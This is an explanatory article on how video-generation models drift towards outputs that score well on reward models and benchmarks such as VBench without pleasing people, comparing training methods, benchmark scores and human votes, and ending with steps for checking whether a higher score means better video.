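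The target of 0.9 was part of the cause. The retrained reward head barely distinguished real from generated latents and scored both at around 0.55. The generator therefore never reached the target, so the reward kept changing it at every step, however good its output was.

CoRe, the full method, changes what both networks learn. The reward head takes about ten training steps for each update of the generator, and minimises

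−log P(preferred real video beats generated video) − 0.5 × log P(preferred real video beats rejected real video)

where P is the Bradley–Terry probability. The first term keeps the reward head up to date with the generator. With that term alone, it could learn to detect any trace of artificial origin, including traces that no viewer would notice. The second term requires it to rank real videos by quality as well.

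The generator no longer has a fixed target. Its reward loss is

max( 0, score of real video − score of generated video )

for a real video with the same prompt and the same amount of noise. Once the generated video scores as high as the real one, the loss is zero and the push stops, which happened on 44% of steps. A further term pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real video, and ordinary training on real videos continues throughout.

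Su and colleagues tested each change by training the generator for 100 more steps from the same starting point. Dynamic degree ended at 56.94 with the fixed target of 0.9 and at 69.44 with the relative target, close to the original 68.06. The feature term raised it to between 81.9 and 84.7, depending on the term's strength. They think the generator learned to copy the camera and object movements of the matching real videos. The feature term also lowered subject consistency among moving clips from 0.95 to 0.90.

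The relative target therefore seems to prevent the loss of motion, at least over 100 steps. The evidence that CoRe makes better videos than the original generator is much weaker. Su and colleagues report that the VBench Total rises from 83.96 to 84.92, but CoRe's Quality and Semantic scores, 85.40 and 82.20, work out to a Total of 84.76. That would put CoRe just behind the rival method SIPO (84.78) instead of first.

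CoRe's row in the table also matches none of the runs in the paper's appendix, which is meant to list them all. A dynamic degree of 86.72 is impossible with 72 clips, since 62.4 of them would have to move. The two appendix runs that use the feature term average 81.0 and 81.4 over the six sub-scores, compared with 81.4 for the original generator.

No human study supports the gain. People might like the extra movement, or they might mind the lower imaging quality and subject consistency more. The dynamic degree score can't show which is true, because it counts any clear motion, including unrequested camera movement.

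### Reward accuracy on unfamiliar videos

Another approach is to build a reward model that remains accurate on videos unlike those it trained on. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested this. Annotators marked single videos as a pass or a fail on physical plausibility, deformed subjects and match to the prompt. The training set had 250,000 videos from the researchers' own organisation, and a separate test set had 50,000 from other generators, including Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0.

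Five annotators agreed more often when they marked single videos pass or fail (77% of the time) than when they compared pairs (55%). Liu and colleagues had found that comparisons train better reward models than marks from 1 to 5. The two results are compatible because choosing between two adjacent marks is much less clear-cut than choosing between a pass and a fail.

The table shows how often each reward model scored a passing video above a failing one. Random scoring would do this about 50% of the time. The in-house videos resemble SoliReward's training data but not the other models' training data.

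| Reward model | Physics and deformity, in-house | Physics and deformity, other generators | Match to prompt, in-house | Match to prompt, other generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoliReward | 78.48% | 80.08% | 79.02% | 60.25% |
| VideoAlign | 54.40% | 71.60% | 49.50% | 49.14% |
| VideoScore | 62.30% | 67.09% | 52.75% | 54.05% |
| VideoPhy | 67.35% | 65.10% | 54.85% | 60.52% |

SoliReward was as accurate in judging physics and deformity on unfamiliar videos as on familiar, in-house ones, but its accuracy in judging match to the prompt was almost 19 points lower on unfamiliar videos, no better than VideoPhy's. Results on familiar videos can also hide differences between reward models. When Lian and colleagues enlarged their model from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, its accuracy on match to the prompt rose only from 77.48% to 78.83% on in-house videos, but from 58.45% to 65.29% on unfamiliar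 ones.

Even the test on unfamiliar videos is easier for a reward model than scoring a generator's videos during training. Veo 3's videos are new to SoliReward but were not made to raise its score, whereas a generator trained on a reward model's scores shifts towards producing whatever that model overrates.

Two of Lian and colleagues' reward models illustrate the difference. The first trained only on pairs of a passing and a failing video. This requires passes to score higher than fails, but one pass can still score far above another because of some irrelevant feature, and a generator can learn to produce that feature. The second also trained on pairs of two passing videos, with the loss

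−½ log P(A beats B) − ½ log P(B beats A)

which is smallest when both scores are equal. Its accuracy was hardly better, 78.27% compared with 77.63%. But when Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo on each reward, using a form of GRPO, the scores of the two generators differed clearly. VBench-2.0's human fidelity score rose from 0.843 to 0.869 with the first reward and to 0.900 with the second. VideoAlign's motion-quality score rose from −0.10 to 0.17 and 0.33.

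The gains were on held-out metrics, so they extended beyond the reward used in training. The generator trained on SoliReward even got a higher VideoAlign motion-quality score than the one trained directly on that score, which reached 0.16. Poor tuning of the VideoAlign run may partly explain this, since training directly on a score would normally raise it most.

No people rated these generators, and a loss of motion could explain some of the improvement. Human fidelity is the average of three scores, for anatomy, clothes and identity. Two-thirds of the gain to 0.900 came from identity, which measures whether a person stays recognisably the same throughout a clip. That is easier if the person hardly moves. Lian and colleagues don't report dynamic degree, a measure of motion, for the trained generators.

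### Penalties that miss the drift

Developers can also restrict how far the generator moves. The details of such a penalty matter a great deal, as Liu and colleagues found when they adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a generator on preferred and rejected pairs, to newer video models. Their derivation gave a KL penalty with a strength of

β × (1 − t)²

where t is the amount of noise, from 0 for a finished video to 1 for pure noise. At t = 0.5 the penalty has a quarter of its full strength, and at t = 0.9 only 1%. The generator was therefore almost free to change in its noisiest steps, and the result was reward hacking and visual artefacts. A constant β made training more stable and improved visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. With that change, the method did better than supervised fine-tuning and than training with extra weight on high-reward videos.

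Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, argue that the usual KL penalty becomes unreliable during training because it compares the new generator with the original one on the new generator's own unfinished videos. As training proceeds, these become unlike anything the original generator learned from, so its predictions for them are unreliable. In one test with a large penalty weight (β = 0.1), the KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but later videos still had unrealistic noise textures.

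Their own method, DDRL, calculates the penalty on a fixed set of videos instead. Training adds noise to a real video and measures how well the generator predicts that noise, as in ordinary training. For each denoising step, it minimises

error in predicting the added noise − advantage × log( probability of the generated step )

where the advantage is GRPO's, divided by β. If the generator forgets how to model real videos, the first term grows, whatever the reward model's score.

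This safeguard is much like the anchor in the fixed-reward run on Wan2.1, where motion disappeared anyway. Ye and colleagues, however, scored decoded videos instead of noisy latents, used policy gradients instead of the reward's own gradient, and trained much larger models for fewer steps. They don't report dynamic degree, so their automatic scores can't show whether DDRL preserved motion, but they also asked people to compare the videos.

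### Blind votes on the trained generators

Ye and colleagues trained the 2-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Cosmos2.5, NVIDIA's model for physically realistic video. They collected about 9,600 votes from 15 people, who saw two videos side by side in random order and chose the better one or a tie. About half of the voters had co-written the paper. Voters didn't know which method had made which video, though a co-author might recognise a familiar style.

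Reward and human preference diverged most clearly after Cosmos2.5 was trained for 256 iterations with VideoAlign as the reward. Flow-GRPO, which uses a KL penalty, and DanceGRPO, which does not, both raised the reward above the original model's, but voters preferred the original's videos. DanceGRPO's videos were over-coloured and stylised, and Flow-GRPO's were blurry and jittery. DDRL, the method they were compared with, also raised the reward, but voters preferred its videos to the original's.

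For the main comparison, Ye and colleagues stopped all methods at 128 iterations to limit the damage. They also spent over 15% of their computing time finding good settings for the competing methods. The table shows the results for the smaller model. A vote of −10.5 means that the method won against DDRL 10.5 percentage points less often than it lost.

| Method | Reward, video from text | Vote against DDRL | Reward, video from an image | Vote against DDRL |
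|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.408 | −22.9 | 0.079 | −4.2 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | −10.5 | 0.254 | −6.4 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | −6.7 | 0.069 | −13.0 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – | 0.177 | – |

DanceGRPO had the highest average reward in both columns, but voters preferred DDRL's videos. In text-to-video generation, DanceGRPO raised VideoAlign's motion score from −0.45 to 0.16 and its visual score from −0.01 to 0.49, but its prompt-match score fell from 1.69 to 1.50. The average reward rose despite that drop because the other two gains were larger. DDRL improved all three scores.

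Votes comparing other generators with DDRL also suggest that DanceGRPO's shorter training, of 128 iterations, improved the videos. Across two model sizes, two rewards and two kinds of input, DDRL's lead over DanceGRPO was smaller than its lead over the original generator in seven of eight cases. If DanceGRPO's videos were better than the original's at 128 iterations and worse at 256, preference rose and then fell while the reward stayed high, as theory predicts. The evidence is indirect, because the published 128-iteration votes don't compare DanceGRPO with the original generator.

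Many of the leads are also small. If the votes were spread evenly over the 24 comparisons, each comparison had about 400, which gives a margin of error of around 7 points when half the votes are ties. A single 4-point lead could therefore be due to chance, but DDRL was ahead in all 24 comparisons, which is very unlikely to be luck.

Ye and colleagues repeated the test on still images. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render readable text, using images from the original generator in place of real data. DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO raised text accuracy from 0.57 to about 0.85, and DDRL raised it to 0.82. Voters preferred DDRL's images to DanceGRPO's by 53 points and to Flow-GRPO's by 22, because the other two methods had simplified the scenes and made the text large and central. In this test, a held-out metric reflected the decline. ImageReward fell from 1.13 to 0.80 for DanceGRPO and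 1.03 for Flow-GRPO, but was 1.14 for DDRL.

With DDRL, the reward and human preference rose together. Voters preferred videos from the DDRL-trained generator to the original generator's in all eight cases, by between 4.2 and 22.9 points. When Ye and colleagues extended training to 256 iterations, the reward rose slightly further, from 0.604 to 0.627 for text-to-video generation, with no loss of preference in additional votes.

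Four of those eight cases used VBench itself as the reward. In text-to-video generation with the smaller model, the VBench reward rose from 0.830 to 0.842 and voters preferred the result by 8.9 points, so training directly on a benchmark's sub-scores doesn't have to make videos worse.

However, this reward averaged only five sub-scores: subject consistency, background consistency, motion smoothness, aesthetic quality and imaging quality. It left out dynamic degree, so it did not penalize still video. In Su and colleagues' slower run with a retrained reward, the average of the same five sub-scores rose from 84.05 to 84.22, even though the number of moving clips fell from 49 to 14.

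## Published models: benchmark scores against human ratings

Outsiders rarely know which scores a developer used to train or select a published model, so they can only compare its benchmark scores with human ratings and look for disagreements. These comparisons cover many more models than the training experiments do, but they can't show what caused a disagreement.

### Benchmarks that agree with people

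Huang and colleagues compared VBench's scores with human ratings when they introduced the benchmark. For each of the 16 sub-scores, they calculated how often each of four models won according to raters and according to the sub-score. The two sets of win rates matched closely every time. A good match on a single sub-score could be luck, since two unrelated rankings of four models agree perfectly one time in 24. Sixteen good matches are much stronger evidence, although they all come from the same four models.

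The raters judged one aspect at a time, so the study did not test whether people would give aspects such as smoothness and correct colours the same relative importance as VBench's weights do.

Some newer benchmarks also report close agreement with human ratings. RBench, which covers videos of robots at work, reports a rank correlation of 0.96 over ten models. VBVR-Bench, which uses fixed rules to score videos on reasoning tasks, reports a correlation above 0.9 over nine models.

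Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) report the highest correlation with human ratings in *WORLDJEN*, which presents a benchmark of the same name. They generated 300 videos, one from each of six models for each of 50 prompts. Seven raters cast 2,696 votes on pairs of unlabelled videos and could not declare a tie. Separately, the researchers gave the language model Gemini 3 Flash frames from each video, and it answered up to 160 questions about the video on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini's answers ranked the six models in the same order as the votes did, which is a rank correlation of 1.

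Inbasekar and colleagues interpret this cautiously because the votes divided the models into a top group of two, a middle group of three and one model clearly in last place, and any method that finds those groups will score highly. When they ran Gemini a second time, two of the middle models changed places. With Gemma 4, which anyone can download and run, 12 of the 15 pairs matched.

### What a high correlation leaves open

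A benchmark can rank ten models well overall and still give no guidance about the best ones. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Human win rate | Benchmark score | Human rank | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 84.0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 62% | 83.6 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 60% | 84.2 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 58% | 83.8 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 52% | 82.0 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 48% | 80.5 | 6 | 6 |
| G | 44% | 79.0 | 7 | 7 |
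| H | 41% | 77.5 | 8 | 8 |
| I | 37% | 76.0 | 9 | 9 |
| J | 34% | 74.0 | 10 | 10 |

With n models and no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences here add up to 10, which gives a correlation of 0.94 for all ten models but zero for the top four alone. If the benchmark had reversed the order of the top four, the correlation for all ten would still be 0.88. A correlation of 0.96 over ten models, like RBench's, is compatible with a correlation of −0.5 among the top three.

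The overall correlation is high because models E to J are easy to tell apart. Adding a few weak or outdated models to a study usually raises the correlation without making the benchmark any better at separating the leading models, which buyers and developers most want to compare.

Averaging has a similar effect. If a scorer picks the better of two videos only 60% of the time, and its errors on different prompts are independent, it will still favour the better model on most of 50 prompts about nine times in ten. In WorldJen, Inbasekar and colleagues fitted weights for Gemini's scores to 1,653 of the votes and used them to predict the other 1,043. The predictions were right 62.6% of the time, but the same method ranked the six models perfectly. The raters agreed with one another only 66.9% of the time, so there wasn't much room for better predictions.

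A scorer like this may be good enough for comparing models but still be a risky training target. Policy-gradient training and best-of-n selection use the score of each output, so they act on errors that would mostly cancel out in a model's average score.

Finally, a validation study can only include models that already exist. When Huang and colleagues tested VBench in 2023, developers had not yet had a chance to train models on its scores. Ye and colleagues have since used five of its sub-scores as a reward, and the 2023 correlation with human ratings doesn't show how well VBench ranks a model trained that way.

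### VBench and human votes on the same six models

Inbasekar and colleagues also ran VBench on their 300 videos to compare it with their own benchmark, so their explanation for VBench's errors deserves a close look.

VBench can calculate only six of its 16 sub-scores for videos made from prompts other than its own, and all six are part of Quality. The table shows human ratings, on an Elo-like scale centred on 1500, next to a Quality score calculated from those six sub-scores using VBench's usual weights and bounds.

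| Model | Human rating | VBench Quality (six sub-scores) | Dynamic degree | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1614 | 81.5 | 88.0 | 65.1 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 1572 | 79.2 | 90.0 | 62.1 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 1518 | 79.3 | 96.0 | 59.9 |
| LTX-2 | 1479 | 78.0 | 100.0 | 57.7 |
| Hunyuan 1.5 | 1462 | 79.8 | 98.0 | 59.2 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 1355 | 76.9 | 96.0 | 56.6 |

Quality scores rank 11 of the 15 model pairs in the same order as the votes, with a rank correlation of 0.60. Two of the four disagreements are between Hunyuan and either Wan 2.2 or LTX-2, and the votes don't clearly separate those three models. The other two involve Kling, which raters clearly preferred to both Wan 2.2 and Hunyuan. On Quality, Kling is practically tied with Wan 2.2 and trails Hunyuan by 0.6 points. By the human ratings, Kling should win about 65% of its matchups with Hunyuan.

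Inbasekar and colleagues blame saturation. They write that VBench's consistency and smoothness scores are all near 0.97–0.99, too close together to rank the models. In their own results, only the motion smoothness scores are that high, ranging from 0.969 to 0.987. Subject consistency ranges from 0.853 to 0.884 and background consistency from 0.911 to 0.929. These ranges are still narrow, but scores in a narrow range can still rank the models if the measurement error is small enough. VBench's rescaling also widens the range for motion smoothness from 1.8 points to about 6.

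Dynamic degree better explains Kling's position. VBench counted 45 of Kling's 50 clips as moving, compared with 49 of Hunyuan's. That four-clip difference adds 0.7 points to Hunyuan's Quality score, more than its lead over Kling. Without dynamic degree, Kling would move just ahead of Hunyuan and well ahead of Wan 2.2, and the Quality ranking would match the votes on 13 of the 15 pairs. Both mismatches would be within the middle group.

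This is the opposite of the frozen-clip problem. Nearly all of these clips moved, and the raters' favourite, Veo, had the lowest dynamic degree. Dynamic degree is a yes-or-no count of moving clips and doesn't measure how convincing the motion is, so once most clips pass, it can rank a model above one that raters prefer.

The missing Semantic score probably matters too. Raters could take the prompt into account, but the Quality score does not depend on it. Gemini gave Hunyuan the lowest marks of the six models for following the prompt (3.90 out of 5, against 4.39 for Kling). The comparison therefore tests part of VBench against overall human preference, a stricter test than the one Huang and colleagues designed VBench to pass.

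The aesthetic quality sub-score alone agrees with the votes on 14 of the 15 pairs. That doesn't justify discarding the other sub-scores, because choosing the best of six after seeing the votes tends to favor one that agreed partly by chance.

Another group of voters ranked some of these models differently. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reproduces the February 2026 ratings from Arena, a public voting site. Five of the six models appear there, although the versions may not match exactly:

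| Model | Arena rating | Order in WorldJen's human votes | Order by VBench Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast (with sound) | 1367 | 1 | 1 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 1218 | 2 | 4 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1171 | 5 | 2 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 1130 | 3 | 3 |
| LTX-2 | 1110 | 4 | 5 |

Arena's voters, like VBench, ranked Hunyuan above Wan 2.2 and LTX-2. VBench Quality agrees with Arena's ratings on the order of eight of the ten model pairs. WorldJen's automatic score also agrees on eight, although it matched WorldJen's own seven raters perfectly. VBench did worse than that score in the WorldJen study, but the two do equally well against Arena's ratings. The two studies used different prompts, however, and people may want different things from different prompts.

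### Score differences of a few tenths of a point

Recent models score close together on VBench's public leaderboard. In a copy from 14 July 2026, nine consecutive entries had Totals between 83.24 and 83.61, including Luma, Kling 1.6, MiniMax-Video-01 and two versions of HunyuanVideo. Models with similar Totals can still differ widely on individual measures such as dynamic degree, which is 44 for Luma and about 71 for HunyuanVideo.

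The same model's score can vary by more than the width of that band. Wan2.1-1.3B scored a Total of 84.26 when its developers generated the videos and 83.31 when VBench's team did. The Quality score hardly differed (85.30 and 85.23), but dynamic degree fell from 85.6 to 65.2 and the Semantic score from 80.1 to 75.7. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain differences that large, so the two teams probably used different settings or differently worded prompts.

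Open-Sora 2.0 changed even more. It has two entries from March 2025, both with videos from its own developers:

| Entry | Total | Quality | Semantic | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Motion smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 81.71 | 82.10 | 80.14 | 20.74 | 98.75 | 99.49 |
| Later | 84.34 | 85.40 | 80.12 | 71.39 | 97.71 | 98.69 |

Eight of the nine Semantic sub-scores are identical to the second decimal place, so the developers seem to have replaced only some of the videos. The new ones had much more motion and were slightly less steady, and the model rose from 39th place to 11th. The rise came from a different choice of videos or settings. People may well have preferred the new videos, since the earlier ones barely moved, but the leaderboard has no human ratings for either set.

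It also shows that, for models this steady, producing still video is no longer a good way to raise a score on this leaderboard. A developer can gain up to six points on the Total by making every clip move.

Visible faults may affect scores less than these changes in settings do. In the HunyuanVideo experiment by Zou and colleagues, malformed objects appeared with MeanFlow, a method that trains a model to cover many denoising steps in one jump. They found that the longest jumps caused catastrophic distortions in large video models, so their own version leaves those out of training. The malformed objects reduced Quality by only 0.7 points, about a fifth of what Open-Sora 2.0 gained from its new videos. The gap in Total was larger, as it works out at 76.7 for MeanFlow and 78.7 for the restricted version.

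VBench's leaderboard can rank a clearly less popular model above a more popular one. In the WorldJen votes, Wan 2.2 A14B was far ahead of Wan 2.1 1.3B, and the ratings imply that it would win about 72% of their matchups. VBench's team generated both models' videos for the leaderboard, where the smaller, older model has a higher Total score (83.31 against 82.61) and a slightly higher Quality score. Wan 2.2 leads only in a second entry, for which the team had a language model rewrite the prompts. The older model's entry doesn't specify whether its prompts were rewritten, so a difference in prompts may explain part of the reversal. When Inbasekar and colleagues gave both models the same prompts, VBench's six sub-scores ranked them in the same order as the human votes.

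### Faster and fine-tuned versions

Distillation trains a fast model, the student, to reproduce in a few steps what a slower model, the teacher, produces in many. The published differences between student and teacher scores are too small to support the idea that distillation moves students towards outputs that score well on the benchmark, though this could explain a student scoring higher than its teacher.

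AccVideo, a distilled version of HunyuanVideo, has a Total score of 83.28 on the leaderboard, against 83.24 for the open-source HunyuanVideo. It scores slightly lower on Quality (84.58 against 85.09) and higher on Semantic (78.06 against 75.82). AccVideo's developers generated its videos, while VBench's team generated HunyuanVideo's. That difference in source may have shifted Wan2.1-1.3B's score by 0.95 points, so AccVideo's lead of 0.04 is negligible.

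Self Forcing, a few-step model built on Wan2.1-1.3B, has a reported Total of 84.31. Its lead over the original depends on which score for the original a reader chooses:

| Source of the score for Wan2.1-1.3B | Total | Lead of Self Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, videos from Wan's developers | 84.26 | 0.05 |
| Baseline reported by Su and colleagues | 83.96 | 0.35 |
| Leaderboard, videos from VBench's team | 83.31 | 1.00 |

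None of these figures measures which model people would prefer. Measuring that would require blind votes between student and teacher on the same prompts. Those votes could still miss a loss of variety, because a student may produce a narrower range of videos than its teacher, and a rater who sees one video from each model can't judge range. The original VBench doesn't measure it either.

InstructVideo, a version of ModelScope that its developers trained on a reward model, shows a larger change. Its Quality score on the leaderboard is 81.56, compared with ModelScope's 78.05, but its Semantic score, which measures how well the videos match their prompts, is 56.81 compared with 66.54. The Total still rises by 0.9 points because Quality counts four times as much. VBench's weights are fixed, so the Total can't show whether people would accept that trade, which depends on how much they care about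 the prompt.

### VBench's leaderboard against public votes

VBench's leaderboard as a whole can be checked against Arena's human ratings, but few models appear on both. Of the 33 entries in Arena's text-to-video table from February 2026, five clearly match one of the roughly 70 entries on VBench's leaderboard. VBench's team generated the videos for all five.

| Model | VBench Total (July 2026 copy) | Arena rating (February 2026) |
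|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 85.06 | 1256 |
| Sora | 84.28 | 1071 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 84.23 with rewritten prompts, 82.61 without | 1130 |
| Mochi 1 | 80.13 | 999 |
| LTX-2 | 79.35 without rewritten prompts | 1110 |

The two lists rank seven of the ten pairs of models in the same order, whichever score is used for Wan 2.2. Two random orderings of five models would match on at least seven pairs about 24% of the time, so a comparison of five models is too small to show whether VBench predicts public votes.

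VBench disagrees with the human ratings on three pairs, putting Sora above Wan 2.2 and both Sora and Mochi above LTX-2. Sora and Wan 2.2 are nearly tied, with Wan 2.2 only 0.05 points behind when its prompts are rewritten. Prompt rewriting may also explain Mochi's lead over LTX-2. It raised Wan 2.2's Total by 1.6 points, and the same gain would put LTX-2 ahead of Mochi, but still well behind Sora, which leads LTX-2 by almost five points.

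Rewriting mainly affected the Semantic score. Wan 2.2's rose from 72.9 to 79.5, with human action up from 83.4 to 96.4 and scene from 34.4 to 56.8. Its Quality score rose by only 0.4, and dynamic degree fell from 68.2 to 61.0. The change in Total lifted the model past 11 other entries. The leaderboard accepts results with or without rewriting and labels only some of them, so neighbouring entries may have used different rules.

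Voters also respond to things that VBench doesn't score. On Arena, Veo 3 with sound has a rating of 1340, 84 points above the silent version, which corresponds to winning about 62% of matchups. The votes are also open to some doubt, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

Later vote tables add no models to the overlap with VBench. Arena (2026) had 246,783 text-to-video votes on 37 models by 6 March, and 420,893 votes on 39 models by 12 May. By the May count, a new ByteDance model and one from Alibaba-ATH had taken the top two places, but neither is on VBench's leaderboard.

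Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, another ranking based on public votes, had 23 models in June 2026, and only LTX-2 was also on VBench's leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which includes releases up to October 2026, has six entries, none of them on VBench's leaderboard. Developers and voters seem to have moved on to newer models faster than VBench has added them.

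The public rankings lack human votes on the models that would be most useful to compare. Seven entries on VBench's leaderboard have higher Totals than Veo 3, but none of them appears in Arena's February table. The seven models' developers generated their own videos for scoring, while VBench's team generated Veo 3's. IPOW has the highest Total, 88.26, which is 3.2 points above Veo 3's. About 1.4 points of that lead come from dynamic degree and 1.5 from the Semantic score. These models may be better than Veo 3, or their developers may have tuned the models or settings to VBench. Human votes on IPOW and Veo 3 would help to decide between these explanations.

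### Copied photographs and an ageing judge

*On Training Sample Memorization* (2021), by Ching-Yuan Bai and colleagues, describes a public competition to generate realistic images that received more than 11,000 models. A generator can easily lower its FID by memorising training images. If it reproduced the whole training set exactly, its FID would be zero, which is lower than even new real photographs would score.

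The organisers expected some entrants to memorise training images, so they scored entries with a modified FID. They compared features to find the training image most similar to each generated image, and multiplied the FID by a penalty if the generated images were too close to training images on average. They then read the code of the 1,000 best entries and labelled the kinds of memorisation they found. Some entrants had memorised training images on purpose, but unintentional memorisation was also common in popular types of generator.

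Here the researchers could identify metric gaming because they had the code. Human ratings would have helped less, because a copied photograph of a dog looks like a real dog, and a rater judging realism would give it the top score. Raters can catch copying only if they can compare the output with the training images or are asked about originality.

GenEval tests whether generated images show the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and scores them mostly with an object detector. In *GenEval 2* (2025), Amita Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval agreed well with human judgement when it was released, but that its scores for current models differed from human judgement by as much as 17.7 percentage points. They concluded from a large human study that the benchmark had been saturated for some time.

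A judge that never changes can become less accurate as models improve. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 10% of correct images and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones:

| Images that are really correct | GenEval-style score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| 95% | 86% | 9 points |
| 100% | 90% | 10 points |

The detector's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out for a mediocre model, but almost all its mistakes on a very good model are wrong rejections, so that model's score is too low. This happens in the example even though the detector hasn't changed and nobody has optimised for it. Newer models could make the error larger if they draw objects in styles that the detector recognises poorly.

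This kind of ageing also makes metric gaming possible. A model that followed every prompt would score 90% in this example. It could score higher only by making images whose objects are easier to detect, perhaps because they are large, separate and on plain backgrounds. Once the best models score close to 90%, a further gain may reflect what the detector can recognise more than how well the images follow the prompts.

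### Why a mismatch does not reveal its cause

A model may score higher than people's ratings would suggest for at least three reasons. Its developers may have optimised for the score, knowingly or not. The metric may have saturated, so that small errors determine the ranking of good models. Or the metric may have been a weak guide to the quality in question even for older models.

Kling ranks below Hunyuan on VBench, which could be due to saturation, a weak metric, optimisation, or more than one of these. Saturation fits because almost every clip passed the motion test and four clips decided the order. A weak metric also fits because the Quality score doesn't account for the prompt and treats all clear motion alike. Hunyuan's developers could also have optimised for the benchmark by choosing a version that did well on it. The scores and votes would look the same in each case, so the explanations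 are hard to separate.

If a metric agreed with human ratings of earlier models but not of newer ones, as GenEval did, it probably wasn't weak from the start. Either saturation or optimisation could explain that pattern, because models improve over the same years that developers learn the benchmark. A large lead on the score makes saturation less likely, but doesn't show whether the lead comes from better videos or from tuning to the metric.

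Knowing how a model was trained would narrow the possibilities further. But a developer who never trained on VBench may still have used it to choose between versions of the model, and published scores don't cover the rejected versions.

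## How to check whether a higher score means better output

A developer can investigate a suspicious gain more thoroughly than an outsider because it has the training records and the earlier version of the model, and can generate as many new clips as the budget allows. The procedure below has six steps. The first five need no human raters and catch many false gains cheaply, but only the sixth measures whether people prefer the new output.

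### Step 1: List every scorer used in development

Start by writing down every score that influenced the model. That means the training rewards, but also any filter that chose the training clips and any score that guided the settings or the choice of checkpoint. Then mark each benchmark sub-score that shares a network, features or human labels with something on the list. For VBench, some of the overlaps would be:

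| Used in development | VBench sub-scores to mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor as a reward | Aesthetic quality | Same network |
| PickScore or HPSv2 as a reward | Background consistency, aesthetic quality | All build on versions of CLIP |
| Similarity of DINO features as a reward | Subject consistency | Same features |
| RAFT to remove still clips from the training data | Dynamic degree | Same network |
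| VBench Total to choose a checkpoint | All 16 | Same benchmark |

The networks used to compute VBench scores depend on the version of the benchmark. For VBench's image-to-video test, *VerseCrafter* (2026) gives DreamSim, an image-similarity network, as an example of the features used to measure background consistency.

A marked sub-score can still reflect a real gain. For example, removing still clips from the training data should produce more motion. But the sub-score is no longer independent evidence, so a claim of improvement needs other evidence.

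Some benchmarks encourage this overlap between training reward and evaluation metric. *AVBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to judge whether video, sound and text match, and removes any overlap between the training clips and the benchmark's test scenarios. It also offers the same networks as a reward for training generators. If a developer uses them to train a generator, that generator's AVBench score is no longer a held-out metric, even if the test prompts remain protected.

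### Step 2: Add held-out metrics built on different features

A second metric helps only if it is likely to fail in different ways from the first. PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score all rose for the FLUX.1 generator whose images became over-saturated, so agreement among three scores can be little better evidence than one score alone.

*VINCIE-NExT* (2026), which presents a video editor, takes its main scores from language models that can view images and video. Because these models may share biases, the paper adds VBench quality scores, which come from specialised networks. The paper acknowledges that VBench scores don't measure whether an edit followed the instruction, so they only supplement the main test.

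Another option is to measure how far the generated videos are from real footage. *Test-Time Noise Guided Adaptation for Realistic Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) reports Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) alongside VBench, and has the generators continue real clips instead of starting from text. This limits differences in subject matter, which could otherwise raise the distance even if the generated videos looked fine. For checking motion, features from a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a video would be better than the I3D features that FVD usually uses.

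A held-out score that stays flat is harder to interpret than one that falls, because the metric may not detect a real improvement. The developer can score the same model several times with different random seeds to find out how much of a change is noise.

### Step 3: Score deliberately bad clips

The next step is to damage the old model's clips in known ways and score them again.

| Damaged version | How to make it | What it catches |
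|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Repeat the first frame | Scores that rise when motion disappears |
| Blurred | Apply the same mild blur to every frame | Scores that rise when fine detail, and any flicker in it, disappears |
| Over-saturated | Increase colour saturation by 20%, then 50% | Scores that rise with vivid colour |

If a damaged version scores as well as the original on a measure, a gain on that measure alone can't support a claim of better video. The frozen test has already found a weakness in FVD, which in one case gave reselected still clips a better score than moving ones. The over-saturated version is useful because generators tend to over-saturate. *VGA-Bench* (2026) describes the colours of generated video as often idealised, with over-saturation a frequent bias.

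The size of the score change also matters. If extra saturation alone raises a score by 0.4 points, and the new model's colours are visibly stronger, a reported gain of 0.5 points is weak evidence of better output.

### Step 4: Score real footage

One check is to score real clips with the same metric, matched to the generated clips in length, resolution, frame rate and compression. If the real clips score worse, a better score no longer means more realistic video, at least in that range of scores. Some image generators have scored better on FID than unseen real photographs, although people still preferred the photographs.

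A low score for real footage doesn't prove that a metric is useless. A hand-held clip of a crowded street may lose points for consistency because the scene changes, and viewers may prefer a polished generated clip to ordinary footage. But the low score does show that a higher score doesn't always mean more lifelike video.

### Step 5: Report sub-scores, motion and diversity

An overall score can hide a poor result on one of its components. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 video generators on scenes in which the camera should, for example, turn away from an event and come back. Among the models with camera controls, Lingbot-World had the best scores for keeping visible objects and events consistent (0.874 and 0.719) but the worst for moving the camera as requested (0.468). These results may be connected, because a scene is easier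 to keep consistent if the camera doesn't go where it should. Lu and colleagues keep the scores separate because an average would hide this weakness.

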